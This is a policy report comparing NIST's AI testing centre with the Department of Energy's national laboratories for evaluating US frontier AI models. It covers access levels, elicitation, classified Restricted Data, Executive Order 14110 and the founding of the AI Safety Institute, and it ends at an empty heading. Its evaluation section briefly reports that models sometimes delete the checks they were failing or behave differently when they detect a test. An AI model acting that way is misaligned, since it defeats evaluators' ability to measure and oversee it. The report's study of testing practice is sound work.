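# The Department of Energy's National Laboratories as an Alternative to NIST for Testing US Frontier AI

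## NIST, the national laboratories and what testing a frontier model involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The US government tests such models mainly through a centre in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce with no power to regulate the companies whose models it tests. The Department of Energy (DOE), which owns 17 national laboratories, does a narrower share of the testing. Three of the laboratories design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. Some members of Congress want to move more of the testing to DOE.

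The choice of which government agency tests the most capable AI models affects the test itself. Staff cannot write questions about secrets they are not cleared to know. An agency without the legal power to require access can see an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. If the results stay on a classified network, a cabinet secretary can read them, but the engineers who could fix the model may not be able to.

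### One evaluation, from terms to report

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, with a defined scoring method. The government might use one to find out, before a new model goes on sale, whether it would help somebody break into computer networks or make a weapon.

Testing an unreleased model starts with an agreement, since nobody outside the company can test it without the company's consent. In May 2026 the NIST centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, covers tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's part as joint work to test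 its frontier models and assess their safeguards, the measures a developer adds to stop people from using a model for harm. The two sides have to settle which version of the model the testers get, for how long, what else the developer will tell them and who may publish what. This stage requires lawyers and someone at the company to answer the testers' questions. It requires almost no computing, and it requires clearances only if part of the test will be secret.

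Time is often the tightest of these terms. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, the paper that reports this, argues that testers with three weeks or less mostly find the obvious weaknesses because they have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

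Testers do not need to negotiate access to a model when its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, because anybody can download them. NIST's centre has evaluated several Chinese models of this kind, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

For everything else, testers need access to the model, and Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of it. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and lets testers fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own data. White-box access gives testers the internal activations and the gradients (the signals that guide training) and lets them retrain the model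 towards any goal they define.

Deeper access makes findings more reliable. Testers can try only a small fraction of the prompts that users might type, so a black-box test may find nothing dangerous simply because the testers didn't try the right prompts. But each deeper level of access also increases the developer's risk. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and gradients bring a thief closer to reconstructing the weights. A developer can still provide white-box access without giving the government the weights. It can let testers examine the internals through a controlled interface while the weights stay on its own servers, or it can have them work on its premises.

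A commercial model refuses many dangerous requests, so testers can't tell whether the model could have done the task. They therefore want a version that doesn't refuse, which they can test without seeing its internal workings. NIST said in May that developers frequently give CAISI models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed.

The hardware needed for testing depends on where the model runs. If testers use the developer's interface, the model runs on the developer's computers, and the testers need a few servers and a budget for queries. If they hold the weights, they have to run the model themselves. For a frontier model, that requires racks of expensive AI chips, engineers to keep them working, and security good enough to stop a foreign intelligence service from copying the weights. Classified networks have no connection to the open internet, so a model undergoing classified tests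 has to run inside the network, either on government machines or in a cloud that the government has approved for classified information. CAISI's 2026 agreements allow for testing in such settings. NIST has also been looking for ways to test models with less sharing of weights and data. CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit whose software NIST plans to use for evaluations that protect both the developer's model and the data owner's data.

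Next, someone has to write the test as tasks that can be scored, such as "Find the flaw in this program and write code that exploits it." "Could this model help to build a weapon?" is too vague to score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out the order of work: decide why you are testing, define the ability you want to measure, and only then pick or build tasks. The network joins nine countries and the European Union, and its guide builds on a draft from the NIST centre, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Both deal with tests that a computer can score, which are among the cheaper kinds to run.

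Even there, tasks become less useful over time. A test can no longer distinguish between good models once they all get nearly full marks, and a model trained on the questions will score higher than its abilities warrant. Keeping the questions secret helps with the second problem. For this reason, AITE, a testing programme NIST launched in July 2026, withholds its data from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, though its first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public-safety video.

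Other tests need people as well as tasks. In red teaming, experts try to make the model produce harmful output or fail. An uplift study measures how much better people do with the model than without it, for instance with only an internet search. These studies are slow because researchers have to recruit participants and give them realistic tasks. Guidance on these studies is recent. The NIST centre published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), in November and will take comments until February 2027.

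Specialists have to write the test tasks. Cyber tasks require people who have found and exploited real security flaws, and biological tasks require virologists or microbiologists. A specialist who knows classified information can write a more probing question, but that question is then classified too, so clearance matters even if the model runs on an ordinary commercial server.

A poorly worded prompt can also make a model fail a task it is able to do. Evaluators try to draw out the model's full ability, for example by rewording the instructions or letting it reason for longer, which they call elicitation. If they tune their prompts on the same questions they later report, the score comes out too high. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends splitting the tasks into non-overlapping sets: two to five tasks for first experiments, roughly 70 to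 80 per cent for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent that nobody looks at before the final run.

Dividing the tasks this way makes the result less precise, because fewer are left for the final run. Suppose a test has 200 tasks and 50 remain for that run. If the model solves half of them, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50), about 7 percentage points, so the model's true success rate could plausibly lie between 36 and 64 per cent. More tasks would narrow the range, but the specialists would have to write them. Machine-learning engineers do the tuning, which uses a lot of computing because every change requires another run.

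Scoring is easy where a program can check the result, such as whether the model got into the target computer. For open-ended answers, a second language model often acts as judge, working from a marking scheme, and a careful evaluator checks a sample of its marks against human ones. The rule for counting attempts can change the result a lot. A model that succeeds one time in ten will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), which is the more relevant figure for an attacker who can keep trying.

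Testers also have to read the transcripts, because models sometimes find the answers online or delete the check they were failing, and both look like success in the scores. A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt reveals that it is being tested, and nobody yet has a dependable way to measure this when the model doesn't mention it.

The report is usually for both the developer, which wants to know what to fix, and the government, which wants to know what the model would let an adversary do. OpenAI said that its work with NIST had yielded insights about two new vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop. Evaluators from other agencies can join CAISI's tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that only the developers and the government could use. Whoever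 writes the report must be able to explain technical results to officials. If it contains classified information, the company also needs staff with clearances to read it, and there may be few of them.

### NIST

NIST was founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and its main work is still measurement. It calibrates instruments, sells reference materials with certified compositions, keeps official time and runs a national database of software vulnerabilities. It is a non-regulatory agency, so it doesn't license products or issue fines. Companies can ignore its guidelines unless they have promised a customer to follow them or a law or regulation makes them binding. By law, federal agencies must meet NIST's security standards for their own computers.

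NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry, and the AI centre's remit reflects that. NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the centre as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing commercial systems. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security. The page's examples of risks it should concentrate on include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not nuclear weapons. The centre is to coordinate with DOE, the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies on methods and some tests. It is also responsible for guarding against foreign regulation that would burden American technology.

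The centre's work with unreleased models depends entirely on those voluntary agreements. A developer that dislikes the terms can decline, and NIST cannot fine it or delay its product. However, the developer has some reason to be frank, because NIST cannot punish it for what the test finds.

The Biden administration set up the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name reflects Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". President Trump's order told every department to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NASA is revising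 its vocabulary under the order, as Friesen (2024) explains in *What is Super Intelligence?*, a page the agency has since updated. In the new government documents "SI" means AI, although developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

### The Department of Energy and its laboratories

DOE is a much larger and odder institution than NIST. It descends from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and it still combines weapons work with energy policy and a great deal of basic science. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) lists the department's 17 laboratories alongside its headquarters offices. The laboratories range from Fermilab, a particle-physics laboratory outside Chicago, to Los Alamos in New Mexico.

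DOE's Office of Science oversees ten of the 17 national laboratories, including Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley. Much of the research at these science laboratories is open, and outside scientists can apply for time on their instruments and supercomputers and publish what they find. DOE's offices for nuclear energy, renewables, fossil fuels and the clean-up of old weapons sites oversee four more. The remaining three, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, are the weapons laboratories. The two kinds of work overlap. Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest, both science laboratories, do classified work on nuclear proliferation, and Livermore publishes plenty of ordinary physics research.

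The weapons laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency that Congress created inside DOE in 2000. NNSA keeps the nuclear stockpile working without test explosions, tries to stop other countries and terrorists from getting nuclear weapons, and sends teams to respond to reported nuclear devices and radiation emergencies. Its involvement in AI comes from its nonproliferation work, in which staff already judge what an outsider would need to know to make a weapon and how close a given person or state has come to making one.

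Most people at the laboratories work for contractors, not the federal government. At 16 of the 17, the government owns the laboratory, though not always the land under it, and a contractor hires the staff and runs it. Civil servants run the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley, a subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia, and partnerships that include the University of California run Los Alamos and Livermore. DOE sets the mission, pays the costs and grades each contractor every year, and the grade determines part of the contractor's fee. Contractors can pay salaries outside the civil-service scale. They can also work for other agencies or companies if DOE approves, so NIST could in principle pay a laboratory to run a test while staying in charge of the programme.

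Like NIST, DOE has no general authority over AI companies, so its laboratories need the developer's consent to test an unreleased commercial model.

### Restricted Data and clearances

Most classified information in the United States is secret because an official decided it should be, under an executive order that a president can rewrite. Nuclear-weapons information is restricted by statute, without an official having to classify it first. The Atomic Energy Act defines as Restricted Data all information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. On the government's reading, this includes a weapon design that a physicist works out alone. The courts have not fully settled whether that reading holds against private citizens. In 1979 the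 government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

A person generally needs a Q or L clearance from DOE to see Restricted Data. A Q clearance can give access to the most sensitive material and requires a background investigation like the one for a top-secret clearance elsewhere in government. An L clearance requires a lighter check and gives access to much less. Holders of either clearance can see only the information they need for their jobs. A NIST scientist with an ordinary top-secret clearance would still need DOE to grant access to Restricted Data, and an investigation from scratch can take many months.

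These rules are awkward to apply to language models. If a model prints a correct, still-secret detail of a nuclear weapon, the text may be Restricted Data even though it came from a private company's computer and nobody involved has a clearance. Only a cleared tester can tell whether the detail is correct, and DOE forbids its cleared staff to confirm or deny such details in public, because confirmation would reveal the secret. So the tester's grade for that answer has to stay on a classified system, and the developer may learn only that something in its model needs fixing.

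## What Executive Order 14110 asked of the Department of Energy

President Biden first split AI testing between NIST and DOE on 30 October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can't give them new money, which only Congress can do, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and covers subjects as varied as visas and robocalls. Section 4.1, which divides up the testing work, is about one page long.

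### Guidelines from NIST, tools from DOE

Both agencies had 270 days, until 26 July 2024. Under section 4.1(a), NIST had to write guidelines to help companies red-team their own models. It also had to extend its frameworks for managing AI risks and writing secure software to cover generative AI, and start work on guidance and benchmarks for measuring what AI systems can do, focusing on harmful abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Most of NIST's other tasks in the order were similar, such as writing guidelines on privacy techniques and a plan for international AI standards.

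The guidelines were meant mainly for "dual-use foundation models", which the order defines, roughly, as large general-purpose models that are very good at dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to be. Its three examples of such tasks are making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

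Section 4.1(b) required the Secretary of Energy to draw up a plan for AI evaluation tools and testbeds, and then carry it out as far as the law and the department's budget allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to test whether a model could produce outputs that might represent "nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure, and energy-security threats or hazards".

Some of these terms are vague. A "nonproliferation" threat is presumably an answer that would help a country or group obtain nuclear material or hide a weapons programme from inspectors, which is a different problem from designing a bomb. The list also doesn't match the definition of a dual-use model. It leaves out deception and radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and it covers hacking only where the target is infrastructure or the energy supply. The list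 was a minimum, and DOE went beyond it. By September 2024, its slides for an advisory committee, *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024), also listed model testing for radiological and cyber threats.

The tools also had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems could do. In practice this means including tasks that the models of 2023 couldn't yet do, so that the tests would still be useful for the next model or two.

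DOE also had to develop guardrails, which could include a filter that recognises and blocks questions about weapon design. The order didn't say how such a filter would get into a commercial product. DOE had no authority over AI companies, so it would have had to persuade developers to use what it built.

Biden allowed DOE to do this work only to guard against the threats, presumably because a good test of weapons knowledge must itself contain weapons knowledge. He also required DOE to use existing solutions, an instruction that appears twice in the same paragraph of the order. Because the order provided no new money, this probably meant adapting machines and methods that the laboratories already had.

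The agencies' duties overlapped somewhat. Both halves of section 4.1 cover biology, and NIST had to work with DOE and the National Science Foundation (NSF) to make testing environments available. More importantly, neither half required anyone to test each new frontier model before its release. The order directed NIST to help developers test their own models and DOE to build tools for particular dangers. It does not mention the AI Safety Institute, which later took on pre-deployment testing. Vice President Harris announced the institute in London the same week.

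The one duty the order placed on developers was in section 4.2, which required those training the largest models to report their plans, security measures and red-team results to the Department of Commerce.

### Advice on weapons, and the remaining tasks

Section 4.4(a)(i) put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge of the government's study of AI and CBRN weapons, although DOE has more expertise on nuclear weapons than any other civilian agency. Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce such weapons, and it had to consult the Secretary of Energy and the White House science office. It also had to draw on experts from DOE, AI companies, universities and outside evaluators to judge what the models could do. In its report to the president, it had to describe which types of model might present a CBRN risk and recommend how to regulate or oversee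 them, including whether to require safety evaluations.

Department of Energy's *Innovation, Safety, and Security* (2023), a blog post from the day after the signing, says that DOE and the White House science office evaluate the threat in consultation with Homeland Security. Under the order, Homeland Security does the evaluating and consults the other two. The error is small, but it makes DOE's authority over weapons testing look larger than it was, because the order had DOE lead on building the tools but only advise on the threat.

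The table lists the tasks that section 4.1 gave to NIST and DOE. It also includes the order's other tasks that named the Secretary of Energy or, for infrastructure, covered DOE as the agency responsible for the energy sector. The dates are calculated from the day the order was signed, using the deadlines it set.

| Section | Task | Lead | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a) | Guidelines, benchmarks and red-teaming guidance | NIST, coordinating with DOE and others | 26 July 2024 |
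| 4.1(b) | Evaluation tools, testbeds and guardrails | DOE | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.2(b) | Thresholds for company reporting | Commerce, consulting DOE and others | None; interim thresholds in the order |
| 4.3(a)(i) | Assessment of AI risks to energy infrastructure, for Homeland Security | DOE for its own sector | 28 January 2024, then yearly |
| 4.4(a)(i) | Study of AI and CBRN misuse | Homeland Security, consulting DOE | 27 April 2024 |
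| 4.4(b)(i) | Framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA | White House science office, consulting DOE and others | 27 April 2024 |
| 4.7(a) | Guidelines for security reviews of federal data | Chief Data Officer Council, consulting DOE and others | 26 July 2024 |
| 5.2(b) | Pilot programme towards training 500 researchers by 2025 | DOE, with NSF | 27 February 2024 |
| 5.2(g)(i)–(iv) | Public report on AI and the electric grid; tools and partnerships for building scientific models | DOE | 27 April 2024 |
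| 5.2(g)(v) | Office to coordinate AI across DOE programmes and the 17 laboratories | DOE | 27 April 2024 |
| 9(c)(i) | Research network on privacy technology | NSF, with DOE | 27 February 2024 |
| 11(c)(ii) | Global AI research agenda | State Department and the US aid agency, with DOE and NSF | 29 October 2024 |

Biden wanted DOE to use AI at least as much as to test it, and much of the work his order assigned to the department has little to do with safety testing. The coordinating office, for instance, comes from the order's provisions on innovation, in a paragraph whose stated aim is to strengthen the country against climate change and build a clean-energy economy.

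### The Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies

DOE launched the office in December 2023, more than four months before the deadline. Helena Fu, until then an adviser to the under secretary for science and innovation, became its director and the department's chief AI officer, ExecutiveGov (2023) reported. The office answered to the same under secretary and covered biotechnology, quantum science and semiconductors as well as AI. Fu said the office would do no research itself, according to The Hill's *Managing emerging technology at the Energy Department*, so the testing stayed with the laboratories and NNSA.

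That month Fu told a House committee that DOE was already running red-team tests and was working with Commerce on the benchmarks that the order had assigned to NIST (Fu, 2023, *Testimony of Helena Fu*). Fu also argued for government involvement in testing on the grounds that companies can't know every relevant threat, because much of the information belongs to the intelligence agencies and the national-security establishment. This is a good argument for including cleared experts in the tests, but it doesn't settle which agency should run them, since those experts can also advise a programme that another department leads.

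At a Senate hearing in September 2024, Fu said that NNSA had taken up the issue before Biden signed the order, and had been evaluating both open and proprietary models "for some time". According to the transcript, U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-404*, Fu also said that DOE was still working on a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute so that the institute could use the laboratories' expertise. The hearing took place almost a year after the order required the two departments to coordinate, and some weeks after the deadline for both halves of section 4.1.

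### The testbeds

The order defines a testbed broadly, as a facility or mechanism for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" of technologies. This definition could cover a secure computer on which experts try to get weapons advice out of a chatbot, or a rack of experimental chips on which engineers measure electricity use. DOE has both kinds of testbed and counts them together.

*Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*, the Department of Energy's overview of the programme, lists dedicated AI testbeds at seven national laboratories. They range from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes. A node is one server in a larger machine, often with four or more AI chips, so 300 nodes might hold 1,200 chips or more. That is more than enough to run a frontier model but far too few to train one. The testbeds are separate from the department's supercomputers, such as Frontier at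 Oak Ridge, and DOE uses them partly to try out hardware and software before committing to them at that scale.

Much of the equipment is for hardware research. Sandia has a board with 48 SpiNNaker2 chips, which imitate the behaviour of neurons and use little power. Livermore has a machine from SambaNova, which makes specialised AI processors, and several laboratories have systems from Cerebras, whose processors are the largest in the world. Researchers use machines like these to find out which designs run fastest or waste the least energy. Some could run a large language model, but a brain-inspired chip is little use for testing whether a commercial chatbot knows how to enrich uranium. The figure of seven laboratories is therefore a poor measure of how many could run a dangerous-capability test.

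DOE teams use some of the machines to red-team AI models. The department has also offered the testbeds to several other agencies and works with them on tests for risks including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Security is probably the most important feature for this work. DOE runs separate systems for open research, sensitive but unclassified information, and classified data, so a tester can put secret questions to a model without moving them to a company's computers.

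It's hard to tell how much of this the order brought about, because DOE had already been building testbeds for decades. When the 270 days ran out, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reported that the department had "developed and expanded" its testbeds and tools. That wording fits Biden's instruction to use what already existed, but the announcement doesn't separate new machines from old ones.

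### What DOE published and what it didn't

The infrastructure assessment was due first, at Homeland Security on 28 January 2024. The next day, agencies reported that they had finished all the 90-day tasks, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). DOE released a public assessment three months later, along with other work described in its *DOE Announces New Actions to Enhance America's Global Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The department called this assessment "initial" and promised to develop it through months of meetings with energy companies and technical experts. The meetings were to consider what could happen to the grid if an AI system failed by accident, if somebody tampered with one, or if an attacker used AI against the grid.

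The same batch included the required report on AI and the grid, a longer-term research agenda from the national laboratories, and a website showing AI tools and models that DOE had developed. DOE also announced $13 million for VoltAIc, which would use AI to speed up permits for clean-energy projects. The two reports are public, but they are mostly about what AI could do for energy.

Much less is public about the work under section 4.1(b). DOE doesn't appear to have published its plan for the tools and testbeds, the evaluation tools themselves, any description of the guardrails, or the results of the tests it ran under the order. *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), a White House fact sheet from October of that year, says DOE had already used its tools to test models' risk to nuclear security, but doesn't name the models or give any findings. It also reports that agencies had completed all of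 the more than one hundred tasks due in the first year on schedule. This is weak evidence about DOE's tools, because agencies were reporting on their own work and the order set no standard for how good a tool had to be before it counted as finished.

NIST's half is easier to check because it produced guidance for others to use, and outsiders could read and criticise it. By the July deadline, NIST had published final versions of both companion frameworks, and the AI Safety Institute had released draft guidelines on preventing misuse of dual-use models for public comment.

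The law on Restricted Data made some of DOE's silence unavoidable, but not all of it. DOE could have published an outline of the plan, or said how many models it had tested and at which laboratories, without helping anyone build a bomb. Section 4.1(b) didn't require DOE to publish anything, though. Where Biden wanted a public document from DOE, as with the grid report, he asked for one in the order.

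### After the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new administration's policy.

The order's revocation in January 2025 had a limited immediate effect on DOE. Nearly all of the department's deadlines had passed, and it didn't need the order to keep running computers it already owned or to study nuclear risks, which is NNSA's job. But the order no longer obliged the Secretary of Energy to maintain evaluation tools for the six kinds of threat or to repeat the infrastructure assessment each year.

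The coordinating office lasted about ten months longer than the order. Mintz's *DOE Organization Update* (2025) still showed it on the organisation chart in May 2025, with Fu as its head, and DOE's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* listed it in September. DOE reorganised in November, and the office became the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). DOE also created an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which FedScoop, a government technology news site, suggested might take over some of the old office's functions.

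The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) says the new office leads and coordinates DOE's work on advanced supercomputers and AI. The firm doesn't mention testing or risk, but its description is short and could easily have left them out. The reorganisation didn't significantly change NNSA, where the nuclear evaluations had begun.

The testbeds also survived. DOE's page *What is Super Intelligence? (SI)*, which uses the vocabulary of Trump's September 2026 order, still lists them, along with adversarial testing of models for CBRN threats and for cyberattacks on the grid. The page gives no budgets or numbers of tests, so it shows that DOE still considers such testing part of its work but not how much testing the laboratories do. The infrastructure work has continued in a different form. In 2026 DOE announced that its cybersecurity office and Livermore had built a platform for energy companies to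 check the security and reliability of the AI models they use.

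## Why the AI Safety Institute was placed in NIST

Biden's order directed NIST to write guidelines and DOE to develop evaluation tools, but it did not assign any agency to test each new frontier model before release. Two days later the administration announced an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and the institute took on that job.

### Who created the institute

On 1 November 2023, the White House said the administration was setting up the institute through the Department of Commerce (*Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives*, 2023). The department announced the institute the same day "at the direction of President Biden" and said it would lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models" (Department of Commerce, 2023).

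The order's text in the Federal Register never mentions an AI safety institute, though people often credit it with creating the institute, as in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), a press release from the office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, a member of the House Science Committee. Biden did use the order to create other bodies, including a White House AI Council and a board to advise Homeland Security on AI. Elizabeth Kelly, who helped lead the drafting of the order at the White House and became the institute's first director, told the Washington AI Network (2024) that the institute doesn't "explicitly appear" in the order but is "very much a creature of it".

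An institute that rests on a president's order has no protection in law. This one survived the order's revocation, but in 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed it and rewrote its remit without asking Congress. In a July 2024 letter with 50 signatories, the Federation of American Scientists (2024) and other groups had already asked the Senate Commerce Committee to authorise the institute within NIST. Representative Jay Obernolte tried to authorise it through a spending bill that year and was still promising legislation in February 2025, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*.

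The founding documents do not set out the options the White House considered or name the official who first suggested NIST. Kelly gave the fullest official explanation in the summer of 2024. Kelly knew the drafting firsthand but was by then also defending a new agency, so officials' statements from November 2023 are better evidence of why they chose NIST.

### The AI Risk Management Framework and NIST's earlier mandates

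The simplest reason officials gave at the time was that the institute would support the duties Biden had just assigned to Commerce. That doesn't explain why NIST got those duties.

The institute was placed in NIST partly because the agency had been doing related work for years. According to NIST, a 2019 executive order from President Trump directed it to plan the government's part in developing technical standards for AI, and in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress called for a framework for managing AI risks. NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, ten months before the institute.

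The framework is a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It has four functions. "Govern" means deciding who is responsible for risks, "map" means working out where a system will operate and whom it could harm, "measure" means testing for those harms, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them. For example, a hospital buying software that reads X-rays might use the framework to decide who checks whether it makes more mistakes with some patients than others, and who can switch it off.

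The White House said in its November fact sheet that the institute would "operationalize" NIST's AI Risk Management Framework by writing guidelines and benchmarks and by running evaluations, including red-teaming. Biden's executive order on AI had also relied on the framework. Homeland Security had to build it into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, the White House budget office had to draw on it for rules on agencies' own use of AI, and its principles were to guide American work on standards abroad. Putting the institute outside NIST would have separated it from the staff who wrote the framework.

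The framework, though, is a weaker reason for having NIST test frontier models than it appears. It advises organisations to measure their risks but contains no test of whether a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. Writing it showed that NIST could get companies, academics and campaigners to agree on a process. Designing a dangerous-capability test requires different skills, and many of the people the institute hired for those skills came from outside NIST. Its head of safety, Paul Christiano, co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers.

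Officials also pointed to NIST's scientific record. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in the founding announcement that the department would build on NIST's "long history of developing standards". Kelly gave a fuller explanation in a July 2024 interview with Gregory Allen at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024)). Allen remarked that government usually assigns basic research and testing to different agencies. Kelly answered that so little was known about AI safety that research, testing and guidance had to inform one another, and that NIST's history of fundamental research was part of why the institute was there.

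This is a good argument for combining the three activities, but it doesn't clearly favour NIST over DOE. The national laboratories do far more basic research than NIST, and testing is a regular part of their work. But they lack NIST's practice of turning research into guidance that companies in many industries adopt, so the work on standards is the only scientific reason officials gave that really distinguishes the two agencies.

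### Industry and voluntary access

NIST often develops methods with the help of consortia of companies, universities and other groups, and officials presented this as an advantage from the start. Raimondo told the AI Safety Summit in Britain that she would "almost certainly" call on people in the audience to join a consortium, according to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*. At the institute's first workshop, on 17 November, the opening speaker told participants that their help had been essential to the framework's success (NIST, 2023). By the following summer, the consortium had more than 280 members, including hospitals and financial firms as well as AI developers, and had started task forces on subjects such as biosecurity and safeguards.

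However, joining a consortium doesn't oblige a company to hand over an unreleased model. The institute needed separate agreements for that, which took most of a year to get. In mid-August 2024 Kelly was still "deep in negotiations". The institute signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, later that month (NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*).

The administration may have chosen NIST because an agency that can't regulate could more easily ask for this access, but that is mostly an inference. Neither the White House nor Commerce gave this reason on 1 November. The speaker at the workshop came close to it by describing the administration's approach as a combination of "ambitious voluntary measures" with standards and evaluation. Kelly came closer in July 2024, saying that the institute wasn't a regulator because frontier models were changing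 so fast that it had to be nimble. Kelly also thought companies were eager to cooperate because a serious accident would set back the whole industry.

The inference is plausible, because a developer has less to fear from testers who can't punish it. But the institute was never completely separate from regulation. The White House said in the founding fact sheet that regulators would use the institute's guidance when considering rules and enforcement on matters such as discrimination and the labelling of AI-generated content. Another Commerce bureau, which answered to the same secretary, collected the compulsory reports under section 4.2 of the order, though Kelly took care to tell the August audience that the institute didn't receive them.

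Like NIST, DOE doesn't regulate AI companies, so NIST's lack of regulatory power does little to explain why the institute wasn't placed in a national laboratory. It is a reason to prefer NIST to an agency like the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court.

### Britain, international standards and the Commerce Secretary

The British government had announced its own AI safety institute a few days before the summit. The White House promised to share information and research with the British institute, and Raimondo committed to a formal partnership.

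This explains the American institute's name and timing better than it explains its placement in NIST. Britain put its own institute in its science and technology department, even though its National Physical Laboratory is a close equivalent of NIST, so an American partner didn't have to be a measurement agency. The two countries agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing, and that August Kelly said Britain had shared test results for one of Anthropic's models.

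NIST's role in international standards is a stronger reason. Committees of national experts write these standards, and companies avoid the cost of adapting when a standard uses their own country's methods. In section 11(b) of the order, Biden put the Secretary of Commerce in charge of preparing an international effort on AI standards, outside military and intelligence matters, with a plan due in 270 days. When Commerce announced the institute, it said the institute would work with similar bodies in allied countries to "align and coordinate" their work. By August 2024 Kelly was preparing a meeting in San Francisco where such institutes would begin working towards common benchmarks. DOE has many scientific partners abroad, but it had not been given responsibility for international AI standards.

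Raimondo's work on AI may have influenced the choice. By November 2023 she had helped secure voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies and shape a code of conduct for developers that the G7 countries had just agreed to. It would be natural for a president to give the new institute to the cabinet member who was already dealing with the companies whose models it would test. Commerce listed both achievements in its announcement, but neither it nor the White House gave them as a reason for the choice, so her influence is also an inference.

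### No record of a DOE option

No known public record shows that the administration considered housing the institute in DOE and rejected the idea. Neither founding announcement mentions the department. In July 2024, Kelly mentioned DOE as one of several departments whose expertise on biological risks the institute could use. The argument that DOE was better equipped for testing appears in a Senate bill, the TEST AI Act, but not in the administration's explanations.

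This silence proves little, because officials seldom publish the options they reject. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can't start requesting papers from Biden's White House until January 2030, and some confidential advice may stay closed until 2037. Most likely, nobody weighed the two agencies against each other in November, because Section 4.1 had already divided the work between them and the institute was meant to support Commerce's part. If so, the choice was made while the order was being drafted, when it may not have been clear to anyone that the institute would end up testing unreleased models.

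### Early objections

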